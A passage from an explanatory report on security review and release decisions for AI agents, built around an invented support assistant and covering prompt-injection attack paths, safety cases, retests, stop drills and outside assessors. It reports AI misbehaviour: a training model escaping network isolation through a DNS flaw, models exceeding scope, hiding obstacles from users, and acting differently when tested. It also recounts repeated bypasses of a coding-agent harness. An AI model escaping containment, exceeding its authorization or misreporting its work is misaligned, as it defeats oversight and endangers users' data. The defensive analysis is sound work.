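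The objection is stronger for a research agent that searches the whole web while working with confidential files. Nobody can list the useful pages in advance, and any search might reveal something from the files. The company could use one agent to search the web and another, which can't send data out, to read the files. But then the second agent couldn't look up anything it found in them, and that ability may be why people buy the product. Some agents of this kind won't pass unless a person approves each request.

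Another objection is that no defence against prompt injection is perfect, so a strict reviewer could block every agent indefinitely. Developers do release models with non-zero injection rates, such as 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 and 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But they don't rely on the model's resistance alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection that reduce the company's dependence on any one safeguard. A customer who connects a model to 40,000 records has to provide some of those layers, because the developer doesn't control which records the customer's tools can open.

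Independent controls can also fail. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September 2026, a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

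It makes sense to insist on tested controls because engineers can correct a DNS setting, then repeat the request that got through and see whether it fails. They have no comparable repair that makes a model ignore every planted instruction.

A longer hold may also add little, because tests can't cover every situation a model will meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this and says the company relies on evaluations and observations in more limited settings. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting exact rates.

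The company should therefore hold a release when a test can settle the open question, such as whether a control exists. Once independent controls cap the harm, the company will probably learn more about the assistant's everyday mistakes from a small release than from another month of testing. Robinson argues that releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge is no longer enough for increasingly powerful AI. That approach is easier to defend for a support assistant that can expose one record at a time.

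Delaying a release can push people towards tools the company doesn't control. Support staff who were promised an assistant might paste customers' emails into their own chatbot accounts, where the company has no logs and can't limit what happens to the data. If that is already common, blocking the official assistant could make customers less safe.

The company should ask staff and check network logs to find out whether people are pasting records into unofficial tools. If they are, they need a safer alternative soon. An assistant that drafts replies, opens only the sender's record and has no web tool could be ready well before the full version. Staff who paste records by hand expose them one at a time, while a single attack on the unrepaired assistant could expose the whole database. The risk of unofficial tools is therefore a good reason to release the assistant with a capability removed,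 but not to ignore a block.

### Safety cases

The reasoning behind a release should be clear enough for someone else to check. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. By 2014, three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one written in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links goals to their evidence.

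A safety case has three main parts. For the repaired version of path 1, they might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An email from one customer can't make the assistant reply with another customer's record |
| Argument | A record can enter a reply only if the lookup tool has opened it. The database server opens only the record registered to the sender's verified address. The model can't change that address, so the claim holds whatever the model does |
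| Evidence | Two engineers' reading of the server code; logs of refused lookups; tests with forged addresses |

A critic can challenge this argument. It would fail, for instance, if the assistant had a memory that carried text from one customer's conversation to the next, because a record could then enter a reply without a new lookup. The company should state in the safety case that the argument depends on the assistant having no such memory, and review the case if anyone proposes a memory feature.

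If the company listed zero leaks in 300 runs directly under the claim, a reader would have to guess why 300 failed emails rule out a successful one. Feakins and colleagues find a similar gap in a published AI safety case, which claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and gives evidence, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers and researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" but leaving out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment, and treat a model as safe because its developer couldn't find a problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design rather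 than because the planes didn't crash in tests.

A safety case written at the end of development can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers do collect evidence when they prepare a proper safety case, and that they start early enough to affect the design.

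The engine comparison applies well to the support assistant. The lookup limit is a design decision, and it gives a better reason to trust the assistant than any number of failed attacks. But the paper is an argument about method, with an illustrative example, and doesn't measure whether safety cases make AI systems safer. The techniques it recommends importing from older industries may also be hard to apply to large language models. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of those industries' quantitative methods may not work well for such unpredictable systems.

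They also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should fit its context and change with the system. The blocking rule is a fixed standard, but it can work alongside a safety case if the rule sets the minimum for any release and the safety case explains how a particular agent meets it. A support company with no safety engineers probably needs the fixed minimum more than an aircraft manufacturer does, because its staff have less experience spotting weak arguments.

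OpenAI has moved some way towards the older practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That moves the argument from deployment to training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

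### How AI developers have made the decision

According to its November account, OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment among employees, and another before external deployment. The reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access.

During research, OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It has concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. Employees can later give a model much wider access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then watches for models that send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations, the same concern as path 2.

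The support company could copy the stages on a smaller scale. Staff would first use the assistant to draft replies that only they can see, and the company would do another release review before letting it reply to customers directly. Path 1 is more dangerous with direct replies because nobody reads them before they are sent, so approval for the staff version shouldn't cover the customer version.

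The best-known model that OpenAI has refused to release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it turned down in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. An agent that exceeds its scope may take actions like the refund promise in path 3, and one that misreports its work makes such actions harder to find.

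OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The "blocker deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from finishing a task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

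OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it communicated poorly with users, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. These decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't help the support company much in setting its own limit.

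In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes the decision depend on competitors as well as on the danger. That can make sense when the danger comes from a technology that several companies are about to have, since a pause by one of them may prevent little harm. It doesn't make sense for a data leak, because a rival's assistant can't expose the support company's customer records. The company prevents the whole leak by holding back its own assistant.

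US agencies leave the decision to an organisation's leaders, who under the October practices should be satisfied with a risk assessment before work starts. But an executive who sees only that the filter had no leaks in 300 runs might approve the support assistant while path 1 is still open. If the approval form required the executive to name the independent control that breaks the path, the executive would find that there isn't one.

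## When a security review is complete

A security review tied to a launch date tends to end when time runs out. To avoid this, the company can agree on completion criteria before the work begins. Someone outside the review should be able to check each criterion from the review file.

| Criterion | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The reviewed version is fixed | The file identifies the model, harness, instructions, tools and permissions, and they match what the company will release |
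| Reviewers have examined every input-effect pair or listed it as unexamined | The list covers every pair from the inventory, with no blanks |
| Every path has a status and evidence | Each record says whether the path is closed, accepted or blocking, and gives an evidence grade |
| Fixes have passed a retest, with variants | The tests ran on the release build, the exact version customers will use |
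| Staff have rehearsed stopping the agent and revoking its access | The drill log shows what stopped, what didn't and how long it took |
| Risk owners have signed the residual risks | Each entry has a name and an expiry date |
| The triggers for a new review are in writing | Each trigger has someone responsible for noticing it |

A review can be complete without ending in a release. If an attack path meets the blocking rule, the reviewers can report that and stop, leaving the retests and signatures for a repaired version. A hold means that a named test is outstanding, so the review isn't complete until someone runs it.

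### Why "no findings" is not a criterion

A reviewer who spends an afternoon on the support assistant and a team that spends a month on it may both find nothing, so the result alone doesn't show how thorough the review was. Even a careful search misses problems, as Liang and colleagues found with their automated auditor.

Requiring an empty list of attack paths before launch would also give reviewers a reason to look less hard, or to argue that a finding doesn't count. And an honest review of the support assistant could never finish, because a thief can always take over a customer's mailbox, and that path stays on the list even after the head of customer service has accepted the risk.

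### Fixing the reviewed version

Engineers often keep changing an agent during its review, so the evidence may come from several slightly different versions. The simplest remedy is to freeze a build, test it and release that same build. If the company gets its model from a provider, it should ask for a dated version that won't change without notice.

The test environment needs a record too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of security tests, describes a hypothetical tester who learns three months after a test that the software was misconfigured. The buyer will want to know whether its own runs used the faulty setup. This has already happened at Irregular, which traced its customers' separate disclosures of escaped agents to the same problem in one test scenario. The commentary recommends recording which version ran, how it was configured,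 who approved it and what changed, as companies already do for changes to live systems.

### Estimating how many paths are missing

Reviewers can estimate how many attack paths they have missed by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If most of the fish in a second catch are marked, the lake probably holds few unmarked fish.

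Suppose two reviewers search for attack paths in the support assistant without consulting each other. The first finds 12 paths and the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first reviewer therefore found 8 of the second reviewer's 10, or 80 per cent. If the first reviewer finds 80 per cent of all paths, the total is

12 ÷ 0.8 = (12 × 10) ÷ 8 = 15.

Together they know of 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 paths, so about one is missing. The overlap matters more than the number of findings. With only 5 paths in common, the same formula would give a total of 24, and they would know of 17.

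The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Its standard error is a little over one path, so two or three missing paths wouldn't be surprising even if the reviewers worked independently and every path were equally easy to find, as the method assumes.

The second assumption is almost never true of attack paths. Both reviewers will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Shared blind spots have the same effect. Suppose the assistant has 20 attack paths, of which 15 are visible in the code and 5 depend on the habits of the support staff. Two engineers who read only the code could find 12 and 10, with 8 in common. They would have found 14 different paths and estimated a total of 15, so they would conclude that one path was missing when six were.

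In the invented review, a support worker reads the list and points out that colleagues sometimes paste one customer's details into another's notes. The lookup limit wouldn't help, because the tool would open the right record and the assistant could quote the wrong person's details from it. It would be a mistake to stop looking at this point, even though the company now knows of 15 paths, the same number as the estimate. Neither engineer could have found this path from the code, so it wasn't one of the 15 in the estimate, and one of those is probably still undiscovered.

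The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer covers email and the other covers web pages, they will share few findings however thorough they are. They also need to agree on when two findings are the same path, since counting one path as two changes the estimate.

The estimate is safest to use as a warning. If it is high, the reviewers should keep searching, but a low estimate is little evidence against paths that neither of them would recognise. A third reviewer with a different job will probably add more than a third engineer. Running the same AI model twice adds even less, because both runs are likely to miss the same things.

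### Novee's repeated findings

A closed attack path can also reopen, as a case from July 2026 illustrates. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He attacked automated workflows in the vendors' own code repositories, using the settings the vendors ship or recommend, and Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets.

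Meged reported several findings to Anthropic, which fixed and paid a bounty for each one. But each fix changed what the harness treated as safe or unsafe, and from that change he could tell where to look next. In the last round he still recovered secrets by a route that none of the earlier fixes had blocked.

The remaining flaw was in the design, and Meged doesn't blame careless patching, since each patch did close its own hole. The harness classified something as safe early on, and later stages relied on that result without checking whether it still held. A series of individually reasonable decisions could therefore still leak data. Meged proposes checking again at the point where a later stage uses the result.

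He also thinks paying for each bypass encourages a vendor to treat every finding as an isolated bug. He prefers the title Google gave its advisory, "Update to the Trust Model", because it presents the problem as structural. The advisory has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

The account comes from Meged, who builds automated attack tools, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much testing agents need. The bounties and Google's advisory support his claim that the flaws were real. His broader claim that all three vendors share one mistaken assumption has less support, because Help Net Security quotes nobody from the vendors.

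### What a retest must cover

If Anthropic had only repeated Meged's original attack after each patch, it would have seen the attack fail every time. A retest therefore has to look for other ways to reach the same harmful effect. OpenAI's guide likewise recommends testing both the intended path and plausible bypasses. For path 1, the retest might look like this:

| What to retest | Example for the lookup limit |
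|---|---|
| The original attack | The email that leaked customer B's record |
| The same goal by another input | The same request inside a quoted earlier message |
| Cases at the edge of the new rule | A forged address; an address that matches two accounts; an address that differs only in capital letters |
| Later stages | Whether B's details turn up in a draft, a log or the next conversation |
| Earlier repairs | Every path the reviewers had already closed |
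| Ordinary use | A customer who asks about their own order still gets the right answer |

Reviewers find the edge cases by reading the repair, because an attacker who can see how the limit behaves will look for them too. The person who wrote the repair shouldn't choose the cases alone, since the ones they forgot are the most likely to fail.

The reviewers also need a rule for when to stop patching. If a second finding gets around the same repair, they should question the design before approving another patch. An email filter would probably reach that point quickly, but the lookup limit is less likely to because it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

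### Rehearsing the stop

OpenAI advises companies to run response drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one for a compromised tool and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Each deployment should also have a document that says who responds, how they stop unsafe work and what must happen before work resumes.

A drill has to test both that the agent stops and that its access is revoked, because neither guarantees the other. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a "stand-down drill". Testers tell the agent to stop, then check that it isn't doing anything and can't reach any system. Agents that work in teams should be tested together, since another agent may carry on with the task.

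Turning off one machine may not be enough to stop an agent, because the agent can be connected to many tools and services at once. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop raised this problem. Parnes adds that the monitoring layers named in the October guidance leave out the identities, access grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A drill should therefore start from a list of every credential the agent holds.

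For the invented support assistant, the testers send 50 dummy emails and order a stop halfway through. The harness stops within a minute, and the database rejects the old service credential when a tester tries it from another machine. But three replies already in the mail server's queue still go out. The engineers add a command that holds the queue, and a second drill passes.

### Who checks the reviewers

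People who built an agent or want to launch it may interpret the completion criteria generously. An outside assessor can correct for that, but only if the company gives them enough access and lets them report what they find.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four groups of "embedded assessors", who will work with its internal systems. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to ITPro, the assessors may see partly trained models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, as each assessment requires. They may also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, sets out the terms for each group.

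| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
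| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

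Critics object mainly to the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees matter because they tell assessors what the assessors are missing. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

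Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said, either to him or publicly, that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

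OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, says the access covers the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

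An assessor with a narrow scope can verify a specific claim. METR, for example, doesn't need access to Slack to analyse records from a training run. But an assessor needs wider access to find problems that nobody thought to put in the scope, and a claim that a review is complete depends on finding them. Apollo Research wrote in October that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access", but its own pilot lasts four months.

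The company with the support assistant could cheaply copy the better terms by hiring a tester who chooses what to test, may speak to any employee and sends the report straight to the board. The report should list every access request the company refused. If the company wants something removed for confidentiality, the tester should say that there is a gap and how it affects the conclusions.

### What AIUC-1 certification adds

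Certification is another outside check. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which developed it with more than 250 security leaders. Schneider explains that it has about 50 requirements, each with a list of the evidence a company must produce. The evidence for preventing unauthorised actions includes the configuration showing which services the agent may reach. An accredited auditor issues a certificate valid for one year and retests the agent every quarter.

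Certification gives a customer more than the company's own claims, and the quarterly retests may catch controls that have stopped working. But the company and auditor first agree on which requirements apply, and record them in a Statement of Applicability. "Core" controls apply by default, but the company chooses whether to include "supplemental" ones. A customer should therefore read the statement as well as the certificate.

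In May 2026 OWASP published a comparison between AIUC-1 and its own Top 10 for agents. The document warns that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so a company may meet every requirement matched to a risk and still be exposed to it. It also found eight areas where OWASP recommends a control that AIUC-1 didn't require or only partly covered. The standard's July release narrowed several of these gaps. By Schneider's reading, this is what remained:

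| Gap found in May | Still missing or optional after July |
|---|---|
| Communication between agents | Protection against someone resending an old message |
| Agent identity and containment | Kill switches and containment while the agent runs |
| Supply chain | Signed descriptions of tools; version control for prompts |
| Cascading failures | Caps on the blast radius; separation of planning from execution |
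| Tool infrastructure | Checks that a tool does only what it advertises |
| Monitoring of the running agent | Sandboxing and checks before execution, which are optional |
| Excessive use and cost | Alerts for abnormal spending |
| Fixed formats for inputs and outputs | Formats enforced between the agent and its model |

Two of these matter for the support assistant. The lookup limit restricts the damage an attack can do and the drill tests a kill switch, but an auditor working from the default list might not ask about either. Schneider warns that such controls are easily lost later, when someone revises the company's controls to match the standard. He records the attack path beside each control so that anyone who wants to remove it can see what it blocks.

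Schneider sells security assessments based on his method, which may influence how much he thinks certification misses. His list of gaps will also go out of date quickly, because AIUC-1 changes every quarter. But he seems right that a company should trace its attack paths first and then see which of the resulting controls an auditor can certify.

### Changes that reopen a review

A sign-off applies to one version of an agent, so the company has to decide which changes invalidate it. OpenAI lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments as reasons to reassess. The table adds changes to the model and to a tool's schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts and returns.

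| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Attack success rates and complaint tests | All tests that involve the model's behaviour |
| Tool schema | The list of effects the tool can cause | Every path that uses the tool, including combinations |
| Permission | The blast radius | Severity ratings and tests of the limit |
| Data source | The lists of untrusted inputs and sensitive data | Every input-effect pair for the new source |
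| Autonomy | The maximum completed effect | Every path that relied on human approval |

The reviewers don't always have to start again. If the company changes the support assistant's model, the code for the lookup limit doesn't change, so the engineers' reading of it still counts. But the tests for unapproved refund promises have to be rerun in full, because they measured how the old model behaved.

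Some changes happen without anyone at the company deciding on them, such as when an outside connector gains the ability to write. OpenAI advises keeping any newly exposed action gated until the appropriate owner reviews it. To detect such a change, the harness can store a hash of each tool's description and refuse to run the tool if the hash no longer matches. As Schneider points out, this check misses a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same, so the network and permission limits are still needed.

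Small changes can also add up. Ten minor edits to the assistant's instructions may each seem too small to justify a review, which is one reason to give a sign-off an expiry date.

### Checks before an agent resumes after an incident

After an incident, a company will want its agent back quickly, and the October 2026 guidance asks for several checks first. Most of them would suit a support desk. National Law Review summarises them:

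- Rebuild the agent from verified copies of the model, harness and tool settings.
- Patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited.
- Confirm that monitoring, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.
- Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Record the decision to resume and the risk that remains, and write a report on what happened.

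If the incident occurred during training, the recovery also shouldn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. According to The Vanguard USA, senior leadership must be satisfied with the risk, as it must before work first starts.

The replay is the easiest check to get wrong. If an email made the unrepaired assistant leak a record 3 per cent of the time, a single replay would show no leak 97 per cent of the time even without a repair. The testers should instead send the harmful tool call from the incident's log directly to the tool and check that the tool rejects it. They then need to test variants, for the same reason that Anthropic's patches weren't enough.

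### The support assistant's sign-off

The invented company decides to release the assistant without its web tool. It also stops the lookup tool from returning the notes field, which closes the path that the support staff member noticed. These changes remove seven of the nine input-effect pairs, leaving the two that begin with an email and end in a reply.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | A frozen build with a dated model version; web tool off; notes field withheld |
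| Input-effect pairs | Seven of nine removed; the other two examined |
| Known paths | 15: six closed by switching off the web tool, six by the lookup limit and one by withholding the notes; two accepted |
| Paths not found | Probably at least one |
| Retests | The server refused every request for another customer's record, including those from forged addresses |
| Stop drill | Passed at the second attempt |
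| Accepted risks | A thief who controls a customer's mailbox; an occasional unapproved refund promise |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service, for 90 days |
| Independent check | An engineer from another team repeated the retests from the evidence file |
| New review if | The model, a tool schema, a permission, a data source or the level of autonomy changes, or a leak occurs |
| Recommendation | Release with the web tool removed |

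The last page lists what the reviewers did not test:

- emails in languages other than English
- emails that plant false facts instead of instructions
- whether staff still read refund requests carefully after several months
- a stop during a day of real traffic, since the drill used 50 emails
- the web tool with any list of approved addresses

None of these gaps requires a hold under the blocking rule. The lookup limit doesn't depend on an email's language or on whether its claims are true, and the web tool is off. The other gaps could lead to wrong answers, bad refund decisions or a slow shutdown, and the head of customer service sees them before signing. To address the first gap, the harness sends emails in other languages to staff until someone has tested the assistant in those languages.
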